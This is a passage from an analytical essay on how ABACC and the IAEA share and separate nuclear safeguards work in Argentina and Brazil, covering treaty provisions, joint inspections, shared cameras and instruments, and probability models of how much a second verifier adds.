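The Bilateral Agreement requires the Secretariat to tell the Commission immediately about any discrepancy it finds in either country's records. The Commission informs the country concerned of any anomaly, and that country must correct it. If a country has broken its commitments, the Commission reports this to both governments.

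ABACC can also carry out special inspections, which let inspectors see more or go to more places than routine inspections allow. It uses them when the information a country provides and the routine inspections are not enough to settle a question.

ABACC can't impose a penalty. If one country commits a serious breach, the other may suspend all or part of the treaty, or end it, and must notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The treaty doesn't define a serious breach, and the two governments have to settle disagreements about its meaning through diplomacy.

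This is an odd remedy, because a country that ended the treaty would also lose its inspectors' access to the plants it was worried about. The threat of exposure is probably the greater deterrent, because a notice to the United Nations that one country had caught the other diverting uranium would badly damage the accused country.

Suppose the Secretariat found evidence against Argentina and the two Argentine commissioners refused to accept it. The Commission might then be unable to agree on a finding, which could delay an official accusation. But the Brazilian commissioners and the Brazilian officers in the Secretariat would have seen the evidence. Brazil could act on it anyway, since the treaty doesn't make the right to suspend or withdraw depend on a decision by the Commission.

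The procedure offers less protection if both governments would rather keep quiet. The Bilateral Agreement requires the Commission to inform the two governments, but doesn't require it to tell anyone else. It also forbids ABACC to disclose confidential information about a country's nuclear programme without that country's consent. The IAEA, however, can refer a case of non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council.

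ABACC's reports for 2021 and 2024 and the annual report it released in 2015 found no breach. NTI's chronology of the agency from 2000 to 2024 mentions none either, though it mostly lists meetings, speeches and inspection counts.

These clean reports have some value because they rest on a large amount of checking. ABACC completed its inspection plan even in 2020, during the pandemic. If a large quantity of declared material had gone missing from a plant, the inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing.

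Outsiders have much less information for judging how strict the agency is. Hundreds of accounting reports will probably contain some discrepancies, if only from clerical errors. The 2024 report gives the number of seals and even the number of people at each training course, but not how many discrepancies inspectors found or how many the Commission asked a government to correct. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the report whether the inspectors are lenient or are strict and inspecting honest governments.

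A clean report is more reassuring if ABACC would be likely to detect and announce a breach. If it would detect and announce nine breaches out of ten, a clean report cuts the odds that one has occurred by nine-tenths. If only one breach in ten would become public, the odds fall by only a tenth. A yearly count of anomalies, without the names of the plants, would help outsiders judge which case is closer to the truth, and it need not reveal anyone's technology.

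## How do ABACC and the IAEA divide and share the work?

The IAEA sees far more of ABACC's work than the public does. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, ABACC has to send the IAEA a report on every inspection. Inspectors from the two agencies usually visit a plant together and often read the same instruments.

The agreement requires the IAEA to check ABACC's findings independently and both agencies to avoid unnecessary duplication, two demands that are hard to reconcile. In the text published by the Centre for International Law, Article 2(c) requires the IAEA to be able to verify the findings of the Common System, the accounting rules that ABACC applies. The IAEA's checks must include "independent measurements and observations", but it must also "take due account of the technical effectiveness" of that system. Under Article 3(b), the two agencies "shall avoid unnecessary duplication of safeguards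 activities".

A Protocol attached to the treaty repeats both demands. Each agency has to "reach its own independent conclusions", and they have to work jointly wherever feasible. The IAEA therefore can't copy ABACC's results or repeat everything ABACC does. The treaty doesn't define "unnecessary" duplication, so the two agencies have had to work out how much is necessary.

### The quarrel over sharing

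ABACC and the IAEA did not agree at first on how to divide the work. In *Afternoon Session*, a talk given in Israel around 1996, Marzo, who worked at ABACC, complained of "very weak coordination" between the two agencies. Each put its own seal on the same containers. IAEA inspectors brought radiation analysers from Vienna although ABACC's inspectors already had the same kind. Five or six people sometimes inspected a very small laboratory that held a few kilograms of material, perhaps only natural uranium, although one significant quantity of natural uranium is more than ten tonnes.

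Marzo, who was a party to the dispute, thought the IAEA's operations staff always resisted coordination and blamed this on their difficult experience with Euratom, the European inspectorate, over the previous 25 years. The IAEA had reasons for caution, since ABACC was only a few years old and each shared seal was one fewer that the IAEA controlled alone.

ABACC's founders wanted something close to the Euratom arrangement. Euratom deals directly with the companies that run nuclear plants, whereas the IAEA has to go through governments (Richter 2008, *Containment and Surveillance*). Argentina and Brazil, however, kept their national nuclear authorities, so information passes from the operator to the national authority, then to ABACC and finally to the IAEA. Marzo found these layers complicated but workable. They also give each government a chance to alter or delay information before any international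 inspector sees it, which European governments have less opportunity to do.

In Article 2 of the Protocol, Argentina and Brazil secured a promise that the IAEA would treat ABACC no less favourably than any regional system of comparable independence and technical quality. ABACC could therefore ask for any concession the IAEA gave Euratom, provided it could show that it was just as independent and capable.

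In February 1995 the two agencies had a first draft of guidelines for coordinating their inspections. Marzo compared the version under discussion a year or so later to "water with sugar", because it did little more than let both agencies read the same electronic seals. They eventually approved the *Guidelines for Coordination of Routine and Ad Hoc Inspection Activities between the Agency and ABACC*. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) calls the approved guidelines a significant improvement. By then they had led to about forty sets of procedures for joint use, in which both agencies draw data from the same cameras, seals or instruments. The agencies also agreed in advance on what equipment to buy.

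The agencies can revise the guidelines for reasons that include new IAEA methods, a fairer split of costs, and changes in ABACC's abilities or independence. In principle, then, the IAEA could ask to share less if it came to doubt ABACC.

Joint inspections are now normal. According to Marzo (2025), ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections, most of them with the IAEA and over 350 of them unannounced. ABACC describes the coordination as excellent in its recent annual reports. It still wants more, and one of its officers argued for expanding cooperation with the IAEA at a conference in Texas in August 2026, according to ABACC (2026). These judgements come from the agency that wanted more sharing from the start. They are good evidence that the practical dispute has eased, but weaker evidence that the two agencies now share the right amount of work.

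### Declarations

Before a joint inspection, both agencies study figures that originate with the plant operator. The operator reports to the national authority, which reports to ABACC. ABACC checks the figures, keeps central accounts for both countries and sends reports to the IAEA. Under Article 7 of the agreement, information about nuclear material and plant design goes through ABACC, and Article 57 requires the same for accounting reports. ABACC has thirty days from the end of each month to report changes in a plant's inventory, and thirty days after a stocktaking to report the result.

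The IAEA therefore has no separate accounting records to compare with ABACC's. It can ask ABACC to clarify a report, and twice a year it sends back its own running total for each material balance area. Comparing the totals would expose a lost report or a typing error, but not a figure that the operator had invented, because both totals would include it.

Governments send a few notices directly to the IAEA, such as those about imports of uranium at an early stage of processing. The two agencies examine each plant's design separately, though ABACC collects the information for both on the IAEA's questionnaire. But they fully share the accounting declarations, so the inspectors' independence has to come from what they do at the plant.

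Inspectors had nearly finished measuring the opening inventories by March 1995, but about a year later the IAEA was still visiting plants to check whether the first declarations were complete.

### Choosing the inspectors

Each agency sends its own inspectors, but the two governments can reject any of them. The IAEA's director general gives the governments the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official he wants to appoint, and they have thirty days to reply. Article 8 lets them object then or later. They object through ABACC, and the treaty doesn't require them to give a reason. The IAEA then has to propose someone else.

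If a government's repeated refusals to accept inspectors would impede inspections, the IAEA's director general can take the matter to its Board of Governors. One or two refusals probably wouldn't lead to that, so a government could get rid of a demanding inspector without much trouble.

ABACC's Commission, whose members are appointed by Argentina and Brazil, must approve ABACC's inspectors. The IAEA cannot veto them. The two agencies' inspectors have different employers and careers, but the countries they inspect have a say in who serves on both teams, so the selection of inspectors is partly shared.

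Some inspectors also train together. ABACC's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes a course that October on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants, for four of ABACC's Argentine inspectors and five from the IAEA. The teachers came from both agencies, the Brazilian navy's technology centre and INB, the company that runs the commercial enrichment plant. Inspectors need people who know the plants to explain them, but if those people left something out, inspectors from both agencies would have the same gap in their knowledge.

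### Planning the visit

ABACC and the IAEA schedule their inspections together. ABACC tells the IAEA what inspection methods it proposes to use and how much time it expects to spend at each plant. Under Article 12 of the Protocol, the IAEA must consider ABACC's inspections when it decides the number, timing and thoroughness of its own. Under Article 13, the result becomes an agreed estimate of the inspection effort for each plant.

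The treaty also sets a ceiling on the IAEA's routine inspections. For a reactor, it is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, the formula is

maximum inspector-days = 100 + 0.4 × E

where E is the plant's inventory or yearly output, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, which gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. The invented fuel plant ships 47,960 kg of uranium at 4 percent. If that is its normal output, E is about 77 and the ceiling is about 131 inspector-days.

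The IAEA must keep its inspections as far below the ceiling as it can while remaining effective. It can inspect less where ABACC reports promptly and ABACC's figures match the IAEA's measurements. Another criterion in Article 79 is how independent the plant operators are of ABACC's safeguards. This is relevant because ABACC's inspectors spend most of the year working in the nuclear industry.

A good record at ABACC therefore leads to fewer visits from the IAEA. This saves money, and it is what "due account" was meant to achieve. It also means the IAEA inspects least where ABACC appears to be doing best, which would be a mistake if ABACC were doing worse than it appeared. The Protocol offers some protection, because the agreed estimates hold only while ABACC carries out its own share of the inspections. If the IAEA thinks ABACC has stopped doing so, a joint committee has to meet as soon as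 possible.

For most routine inspections, the IAEA must give ABACC and the country a week's notice. The minimum is 24 hours for plants (other than reactors) that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. The IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice, but under the Protocol, the agencies should coordinate even these where feasible. People in both agencies may then know the date of an unannounced inspection, and half of ABACC's permanent officers come from the country being inspected. The treaty doesn't specify how they should keep the date secret.

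ABACC and the IAEA share all the planning of a joint inspection. Marzo and colleagues describe common approaches for whole types of plant, including enrichment plants, where the two agencies arranged unannounced visits and the wiping of surfaces to check for uranium particles. The agencies also wrote joint guidelines for two types of power reactor. In 2024 they held 28 technical meetings, some of them with the national authorities. On site, ABACC's inspectors coordinate the joint work. Most of these inspectors are engineers on loan from other jobs, and some inspect for only a week or two a year.

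### Samples

Article 17 of the Protocol requires that samples for the two agencies be "drawn from the same randomly selected items" and taken together, unless ABACC doesn't need any. In the invented plant with 200 drums, where 18 is a large enough sample, both agencies would take material from the same 18. If each chose its own, they might open as many as 36 different drums and would be more likely to detect a theft.

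Sampling the same drums makes it easier to check the two inspectorates against each other. Suppose ABACC finds uranium enriched to 4 percent and the IAEA finds 3.6 percent. Both results might be right if the samples came from different drums, but if they came from the same well-mixed drum, at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake, or someone has tampered with a sample. The drawback is that the inspectorates check fewer of the operator's drums, though opening fewer drums also interrupts the plant less.

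ABACC and the IAEA choose all the items jointly but have separate samples. The IAEA may also watch the operator take samples for the plant's own accounts and obtain duplicates.

### Measurements

Article 72 of the treaty allows the IAEA to make independent measurements of all the nuclear material under safeguards and to check the calibration of the instruments. Article 73 lets it arrange to use its own equipment, and the IAEA pays for any additional measurements its inspectors request.

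In practice, the two agencies share many of their instruments. Peixoto, Oliveira and do Canto (2008), in *Safeguards in Latin American Countries*, list equipment in common use at Argentine and Brazilian plants:

| Shared equipment in 2008 | Where |
|---|---|
| Balances and weights | All plants |
| Hand-held detectors for identifying nuclear material | All plants |
| Gauges that measure the thickness of container walls | All plants |
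| Portable radiation analysers | Many plants |
| Neutron collars, which measure the uranium-235 in fresh fuel | Fuel fabrication plants |
| Neutron and gamma-ray detectors | Aramar enrichment plant, Brazil |

The portable analysers had been one of Marzo's complaints in the 1990s, when each agency brought its own.

Inspectors can use the known weights on this list to test a scale and catch a fault like the one imagined earlier, which made partly emptied drums appear full. If each agency brought its own weight, an error in one of them would show up as a disagreement. If the agencies share a single set, an error in the weights could lead both to pass the same bad scale. This isn't very likely with steel weights, which rarely change by much. It is a more serious concern with a radiation detector, whose result also depends on its settings and on the software that interprets the signal.

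Peixoto and colleagues present data authentication as the basis for drawing independent conclusions from shared equipment. It lets an agency confirm that a reading came from a particular instrument and that nobody, including the other agency, has altered it since. However, a wrong reading from a badly calibrated detector can still pass authentication.

ABACC and the IAEA share some of the measurement work. The IAEA keeps the right to bring a second instrument, and the protection this offers depends on how often it does so. ABACC's annual report for 2024 doesn't include that figure.

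### Cameras and seals

Between visits, the two agencies rely largely on the same devices. ABACC counted 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024 and owned 47 of them. The agencies share their surveillance equipment regardless of which one owns it. In 2008 they also shared two types of seal at many plants, along with the software for reviewing the cameras' images. The treaty lets the IAEA apply its own seals if the parties have agreed to this in the plant's detailed arrangements.

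Each agency has to be sure that the other hasn't interfered with a shared camera. A digital certificate, an electronic credential installed in the camera, helps by letting the camera sign its images so that reviewers can tell whether they are genuine. The agencies install the certificate together so that neither has to trust the other to have done it honestly.

The pandemic prevented inspectors from meeting in person to jointly key the new surveillance cameras, some of which ABACC had supplied. In 2021 the agencies tried it by video link for the first time, using several high-resolution cameras so that ABACC could witness the work. They wrote the method up as a joint procedure, *ABACC-IAEA Remotely Witnessed Joint Keying of NGSS Cameras*.

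The Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) is a camera that the IAEA developed over more than five years with other inspectorates and commercial suppliers. According to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), the IAEA planned to replace more than 1,200 cameras worldwide with it and paid for outside assessments of the supplier's reliability. ABACC thus gets a better-tested camera than an agency of its size could easily develop alone, but it also gets any design flaws that those tests missed.

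ABACC and the IAEA share cameras and seals almost completely. A certificate can't show whether a camera points the wrong way or a stack of crates blocks its view. Two people reviewing the same footage might notice the crates, but neither has a second camera angle. Each plant has several kinds of evidence, though, so if a drum leaves unseen by the camera, the next stocktaking should still show that it is missing.

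### Record audits

Inspectors also compare the plant's records with the reports ABACC has received. Article 70 gives the IAEA the right to make this comparison itself, and the plant must keep its records for at least five years.

Both agencies do their audits with software written by ABACC. The IAEA adopted the first version, SJAR, for joint audits in 2004, according to ABACC. By 2021 the agencies were routinely using a new version, NSJAR, together. In 2024 they held two courses on it, one for nine people in Rio de Janeiro and one for eight in Buenos Aires. Before each visit, ABACC's accounting staff also give their inspectors working papers listing the earlier inventory and the changes since then.

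The IAEA has to verify ABACC's findings, so auditing with ABACC's own program is a considerable concession. If the program didn't detect that an operator had listed the same drum under two numbers, both agencies' auditors would accept an inventory one drum too large. Inspectors might still find the error when they counted the drums, so the weakness matters most where the material is hard to see or reach.

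The agencies now fully share the record audit, but the treaty doesn't require the IAEA to use this software. The IAEA could occasionally audit a plant's records with its own program, which would cost little compared with installing another set of cameras.

### Laboratories

The agencies work more separately on chemical analysis. ABACC sends its samples to a network of laboratories in Argentina and Brazil. The IAEA may send its own samples elsewhere, and it can test a local laboratory by asking it to analyse a standard sample of known composition. The IAEA's checks are especially valuable here because ABACC's laboratories are in the countries under inspection.

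The agencies test the laboratories by intercomparison, in which several laboratories analyse identical material and compare their results. ABACC's *Annual Technical Meeting* describes an October 2025 meeting at IAEA headquarters about one such exercise, in which ABACC's network took part. A laboratory that always reads slightly high will stand out from the others, but the exercise may not reveal a mistake that all the laboratories make, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty reference material. Laboratories also know when they are being tested, so a good result shows they can analyse uranium accurately but doesn't prove they reported every real sample honestly.

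The IAEA doesn't automatically adopt the methods ABACC develops. For example, the IAEA and laboratories in several countries had helped validate ABACC's method of sampling uranium gas with alumina pellets, but in 2024 ABACC was still seeking the IAEA's approval for its routine use.

ABACC and the IAEA do most of their laboratory work separately, but they share tests of its quality. This separate work gives the IAEA its best chance of finding an error that ABACC has missed, though only in the drums that the agencies chose together.

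### Conclusions

Each agency then makes its own evaluation. Article 31 requires the IAEA to state, for every material balance area, how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. The IAEA must also give ABACC its inspection results and conclusions.

ABACC gives more in return, as Article 16 of the Protocol requires it to send the IAEA "its inspection reports for all ABACC inspections performed under the Agreement". These can be informative, because ABACC asks its inspectors to record discrepancies, judge whether the checks were adequate and recommend further action. The IAEA can look for patterns across years of such reports. If IAEA staff have not yet reached their own conclusion, reading that ABACC found nothing wrong may also influence their judgement. The Protocol does not require the IAEA to finish its evaluation before reading ABACC's reports.

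Under Article 10, inspectors stop tracking material only when ABACC and the IAEA have both determined that it has been used up, or diluted or scattered beyond recovery. An operator who wanted to write off usable uranium as waste would have to convince both agencies. The treaty doesn't require them to agree on most other findings, and the IAEA can report a problem that ABACC has dismissed.

The two agencies reach separate conclusions, although they rely on much of the same evidence. If they disagreed about a plant, outsiders might not hear of it, because the treaty forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns, apart from summaries that its Board and the countries concerned have approved. ABACC's annual reports for 2021 and 2024 mention no disagreement over a finding.

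### Escalation

Under the Bilateral Agreement, ABACC's Commission need only tell the two governments about a breach. The Quadripartite Agreement partly closes this gap. Article 66 requires ABACC to make a special report to the IAEA without delay if an incident leads it to believe that more than a specified amount of nuclear material may be missing, or if the containment has unexpectedly changed, for example through a broken seal, so that someone could have removed material. Even if both governments wanted to keep such a loss quiet, ABACC could not do so without breaking a treaty with the IAEA.

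ABACC might still do so, since the two governments control its Commission. But IAEA inspectors would usually have attended the same inspection and would have their own notes and samples.

Once a problem reaches Vienna, the IAEA's Board of Governors has two main powers. Under Article 14, it can call on ABACC or the country to take a step at once if it decides the step is "essential and urgent" for verification. For example, the country might have to let inspectors measure a store before the operator moves the contents. The country can't delay this by starting a legal dispute. Inspectors can also ask for a special inspection.

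Under Article 15, which covers the most serious cases, the Board may act if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not need proof of diversion, so a government that kept inspectors away from its uranium could face the same consequences as one whose uranium had disappeared. The Board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council and cut off IAEA assistance. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

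Other disputes about the treaty can go to five arbitrators under Article 22. The IAEA chooses two of them, and Argentina, Brazil and ABACC together choose another two. Those four elect the chair. Decisions need three votes and are binding. Nobody can use arbitration to challenge a finding by the Board under Article 15.

This puts ABACC on the same side as the countries it inspects. An ABACC official who disagreed with the two governments about a dispute would still have to choose arbitrators jointly with them. Under the treaty, the countries also raise any objections to IAEA inspectors through ABACC. ABACC therefore inspects the two countries and also represents them in some dealings with the IAEA.

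A Liaison Committee handles more ordinary problems. ABACC, the IAEA and the two governments use it to review how the agencies coordinate, including the estimates of inspection effort for each plant. If the members can't settle a problem over these estimates, they may propose changing them. According to ABACC, the committee last met on 3 November 2026 in Rio de Janeiro, with both national nuclear authorities and both foreign ministries present. By its own numbering this was its 24th meeting, which is fewer than the one a year the Protocol has required since 1994. It has recently met about once a year, with its 19th meeting in 2021 and its 22nd in 2024. A subcommittee meets separately to discuss unresolved issues.

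The two inspectorates also share a legal weakness. Under Article 26, the Quadripartite Agreement lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil remain parties to the Bilateral Agreement. If one country ended that agreement after catching the other cheating, doing so could undermine the IAEA's inspections as well as ABACC's. The danger is smaller than in 1991 because both countries have since joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which separately obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards.

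### The stages side by side

The two agencies share most in the middle of a joint inspection, where they gather the evidence, and are most separate in the laboratory and when they judge the results:

| Stage | Treaty rule | Practice | Separate or shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | State information reaches the IAEA through ABACC (Articles 7 and 57) | One set of accounts, with twice-yearly comparison of totals | Fully shared |
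| Inspector designation | The governments may object to IAEA inspectors (Article 8) | Separate staff, some joint training | Partly shared |
| Planning | ABACC's effort affects the IAEA's (Protocol, Articles 12–13) | Joint timetable and inspection methods | Fully shared |
| Sampling | Same randomly selected items (Protocol, Article 17) | Each agency takes its own portion | Fully shared choice, separate samples |
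| Measurement | The IAEA must measure independently (Article 2(c)) | Many instruments in common use | Partly shared |
| Cameras and seals | The IAEA may use its own, by agreement (Article 73) | 80 cameras in 2024, certificates installed jointly | Almost fully shared |
| Record audits | The IAEA may compare records with reports (Article 70) | Both use ABACC's software | Fully shared |
| Laboratories | The IAEA may ship its own samples (Article 73) | ABACC uses Argentine and Brazilian laboratories; intercomparisons test them | Mostly separate |
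| Conclusions | Each reaches its own (Protocol, Article 1) | The IAEA receives ABACC's inspection reports (Protocol, Article 16) | Separate, from much the same evidence |
| Escalation | ABACC must report suspected losses to the IAEA (Article 66); the Board can act alone (Articles 14–15) | ABACC goes to its Commission, the IAEA to its Board | Separate |

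## How much assurance does the second verifier add?

How much assurance the second verifier adds depends on what goes wrong. It would catch most of what the first one missed if ABACC and the IAEA never made the same mistake, but they gather much of their evidence together, so they will have some mistakes in common.

### Three kinds of independence

Two inspectorates are institutionally independent if nobody can give orders to both, fund both or dismiss the staff of both. ABACC and the IAEA largely meet this standard. ABACC's Commission has no authority over the IAEA, and the IAEA's Board of Governors can't tell ABACC to drop an inquiry. Argentina and Brazil belong to both bodies, but they control ABACC outright and are only two of the IAEA's many members.

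Technical independence means that each agency gathers its own evidence, using separate samples, instruments and laboratories. The agencies are much less independent in this sense, because they share the accounts, the choice of drums and nearly all the cameras.

Inspectorates have motivational independence if they have different reasons to find or overlook a violation. A Brazilian engineer inspecting an Argentine plant has a personal stake in Argentina not building a bomb. An IAEA inspector from Finland has less at stake, but also loses nothing if a scandal wrecks the two countries' partnership.

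Independent agencies and independent equipment guard against different failures, so neither can replace the other. Having separate employers makes it harder for a minister to silence both agencies, but it doesn't help if the camera they share is pointed the wrong way. A second camera would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help if the inspectors didn't want to know what it showed.

The IAEA has long recognised the technical problem with sharing equipment. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) lists doubt about the independence of the IAEA's conclusions among the drawbacks. Tolk worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Zendel at the IAEA. They argue that the IAEA must treat a sharing partner as a potential adversary unless its director general orders otherwise. Its staff therefore analyse each shared system for weaknesses beforehand and keep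 the equipment under seal. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) identifies ABACC as one of these partners.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each verifier misses a diversion with probability m = 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate for the real agencies. If their failures are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two separate brake circuits. By the same reasoning, if each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

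Now suppose a single cause, such as a badly placed camera, blinds both verifiers with probability c. The rest of the time they fail independently. To keep each verifier's total at m, its chance of missing the diversion when the shared cause is absent has to be (m − c)/(1 − c). The probability that both miss is then

c + (m − c)²/(1 − c)

| Probability of a shared failure (c) | Both verifiers miss | Share of the first verifier's misses that the second catches |
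|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 44% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0% |

In the last row every miss has a shared cause, so the second verifier adds nothing, however good its staff are.

Adding more verifiers would do little to fix this. With c at 0.1, a third inspectorate with the same weakness would lower the chance that everyone misses only from 0.111 to 0.101. Halving the shared weakness would lower it to 0.074 with only the original two inspectorates. A few separate instruments could therefore add more assurance than another agency.

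Engineers do a similar calculation for backup pumps and generators at nuclear plants. A handbook for analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a "beta factor" model that divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and a fraction, β, that affect the whole group at once. When half the failures are shared, as with c = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the model gives 0.11, almost the same answer.

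The handbook lists four things that tend to link failures: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. Even quite different machines can share a weak part. In 1998 the packing that seals the pumps at the Sequoyah plant failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps, although the plant has two kinds of drive so that one should work when the other doesn't. Similarly, ABACC and IAEA inspectors have different employers but use the same cameras. Their methods are also linked, because the Protocol published by the Centre for International Law requires ABACC's technical procedures to be compatible with the IAEA's, including those for choosing random samples and checking measurement standards. Joint inspections would be difficult otherwise, but a flaw in the method could affect both agencies.

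Inspections also differ from pumps because pumps break by accident, while a diverter looks for weaknesses. Suppose the shared camera has a blind spot in one store in ten. For a diverter who picks a store at random, c is 0.1. But a diverter who has found a blind spot will use that store, and the camera will then fail both agencies every time. An average over all stores would make the arrangement look safer than it is.

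### Which drums to open

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains how the IAEA calculates part of its inspectors' chance of success. Detection probability is the chance that inspectors identify at least one falsified item, assuming that someone has diverted one significant quantity. Inspectors have to pick a falsified item and then recognise it as false, which under the IAEA's procedure means finding a gap of more than three standard deviations between the measured and declared amounts. The diverter can empty a few items or take a little from many, so the IAEA calculates the detection probability for a range of strategies and reports the lowest.

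Take a store of 100 drums, of which an operator has falsified five. Measurement is perfect, so inspectors will recognise any falsified drum they test. The chance that an inspectorate testing 20 drums misses all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

If a second inspectorate tests the same 20 drums, the chance that both miss is still 32 percent. If it draws its own random sample of 20, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

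That improvement comes from opening more drums. Two separate samples of 20 overlap by four drums on average, so the inspectorates open about 36 different ones. A single inspectorate testing 40 would do even better, missing all five only 7 percent of the time. On this evidence alone, giving one agency a bigger budget would be simpler.

A bigger sample doesn't help, however, if the inspectorate's laboratory is faulty or its inspector is corrupt. Suppose each inspectorate has a 20 percent chance of botching its whole inspection in this way, independently of the other. The chances of missing the diversion become:

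| Who tests what | Perfect inspectorates | Inspectorates that botch 20% of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One inspectorate, 20 drums | 32% | 46% |
| Two inspectorates, the same 20 drums | 32% | 35% |
| One inspectorate, 40 drums | 7% | 26% |
| Two inspectorates, separate draws of 20 | 10% | 21% |

If an inspectorate can fail, two inspectorates that draw separate samples are more likely to detect a theft than one that draws a sample twice as large. Even when both test the same 20 drums, the second test lowers the chance of missing a theft from 46 to 35 percent. This repeat test protects against a failure by one inspectorate, but it can't detect a theft from drums that neither opened.

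ABACC and the IAEA take their samples from the same drums, which lets them compare their laboratories directly. Suppose enrichment varies by about 0.1 percentage points from drum to drum, and each laboratory's random error is only 0.01 points. If each laboratory tests a different set of 20 drums, their averages will typically differ by about 0.03 points by chance, enough to hide a laboratory that always reads 0.02 points too low. If both test the same 20 drums, chance accounts for a difference of only about 0.003 points, so the 0.02-point error stands out.

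The laboratories that tested ABACC's method of sampling uranium gas relied on the same principle. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Inspection innovation*, each analysed 16 subsamples from four reference materials, half taken with the new method and half with an older one. The organisers assigned the sample tubes to laboratories at random.

The agencies could get most of both benefits by testing five drums in common and 15 more each. They would open 35 drums in total and miss the diversion about 11 percent of the time, and they could still compare their laboratories' results on the five shared drums. Taking laboratory samples this way would require changing the Protocol's same-item rule, but the rule doesn't seem to stop IAEA inspectors from checking other drums with a portable detector.

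Real plants can be harder to verify than the invented store. Bevill and colleagues work through an enrichment plant with made-up figures that they describe as representative of real calculations. The plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors make 44 measurements on them. The diverter's best plan is to take almost everything from one cylinder and the remaining fifth of a significant quantity from the plant's depleted uranium. The inspectors have an 11.2 percent chance of detecting this. An independent second inspection of the same size would raise the chance to about 21 percent, whereas retesting the same cylinders would barely change it. These figures cover only random measurements, and seals, cameras and accounting would add to the chance of detection.

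Bevill and colleagues calculate the probability that one inspectorate detects a theft. No public study seems to estimate the joint detection probability of ABACC and the IAEA. To combine different groups of material, Bevill and colleagues multiply the chances of missing the theft in each group. Using the same formula to combine two inspectorates would assume that they fail independently, which is in doubt.

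### Who would notice, and who would report it?

The agencies have different strengths, depending on who is cheating or failing:

| Threat | ABACC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| One state diverts alone | Strong motive through the neighbour's inspectors; can alert the neighbour's government | Strong motive; can go to the Security Council |
| Both states collude | Little motive, since both its masters want silence | Strong motive, but relies partly on evidence that passes through ABACC |
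| The IAEA fails | Motive unaffected; can alert the two governments only | May not notice its own failure, or may be unable to act |

Dual verification works best when one state cheats alone. If Argentina falsified the contents of drums at a fuel plant, it could not easily bribe both the Brazilian inspectors sent by ABACC and the IAEA's inspectors. Even if Argentine officials blocked a finding inside ABACC, Brazil would still know what its inspectors had seen.

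Argentina would have some advantages too. Its operator would supply the accounts that both agencies use, and the Argentine officers at ABACC might know which instruments inspectors planned to use and how well they worked. Tolk and Zendel warn that safeguards are easier to defeat when a state knows exactly how the equipment performs or can see its data. They advise against sharing measurements before the operator has declared its own figures, because the operator could adjust its declaration to match. ABACC adds inspectors who have good reason to be thorough, but it also gives the suspected state a closer view of the inspection.

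If the two states colluded, ABACC would lose most of its value, because they control it. An honest officer might still discover that uranium was missing, but nobody above that officer would want to send the IAEA the report that the treaty requires. The IAEA would be the only verifier with a reason to report the problem. It might be in a worse position than if ABACC had never existed, because it would be auditing records with ABACC's software and reviewing footage from cameras that mostly belong to ABACC. Its separate laboratory analysis would be especially important.

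A joint bomb programme is hard to imagine, since each country would be helping to arm its neighbour. One country might more plausibly keep quiet about a minor violation by the other, much as Argentina let the Cachimbo explanation pass in 1986. Keeping quiet would also involve fewer people than a joint programme and leave less evidence.

If the IAEA fails, ABACC's value depends on why it failed. ABACC's laboratories could expose an error in an IAEA laboratory, because the two agencies have separate samples from the same drum, but they couldn't detect a fault in a camera that both agencies use.

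Lack of money is a more gradual danger. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The head of its safeguards department expected the workload to keep growing, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Finch and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that the IAEA's budget was not growing as fast as its workload. If the IAEA had to cut its visits to South America, ABACC could continue with its own inspectors and cameras.

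A financial crisis in Argentina or Brazil would damage ABACC more than the IAEA, because ABACC has no other members to pay for it, but it could also affect the IAEA slightly. Brazil's treasury pays into both agencies. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, found that in September 2022 Brazil and Iran were the only countries in its survey that still owed part of their 2021 contributions to the IAEA. That finding is old and doesn't show that Brazil was short of money for ABACC.

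Political failure usually comes after detection. The IAEA's inspectors might find a violation and its Board might hesitate to act, perhaps because the accused state had powerful allies. ABACC can't refer a case to the Security Council in the Board's place, but it can make sure that the neighbouring government has the evidence, and that government could raise the matter at the United Nations itself. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, asks whether overlapping agencies are wasteful or a hedge against political uncertainty. In this case ABACC is a hedge, but mainly for Argentina and Brazil, because other governments would have to rely on the neighbour's account of what its inspectors had found.

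### When a second checker makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could reduce security. Each of his three reasons has a counterpart in South America.

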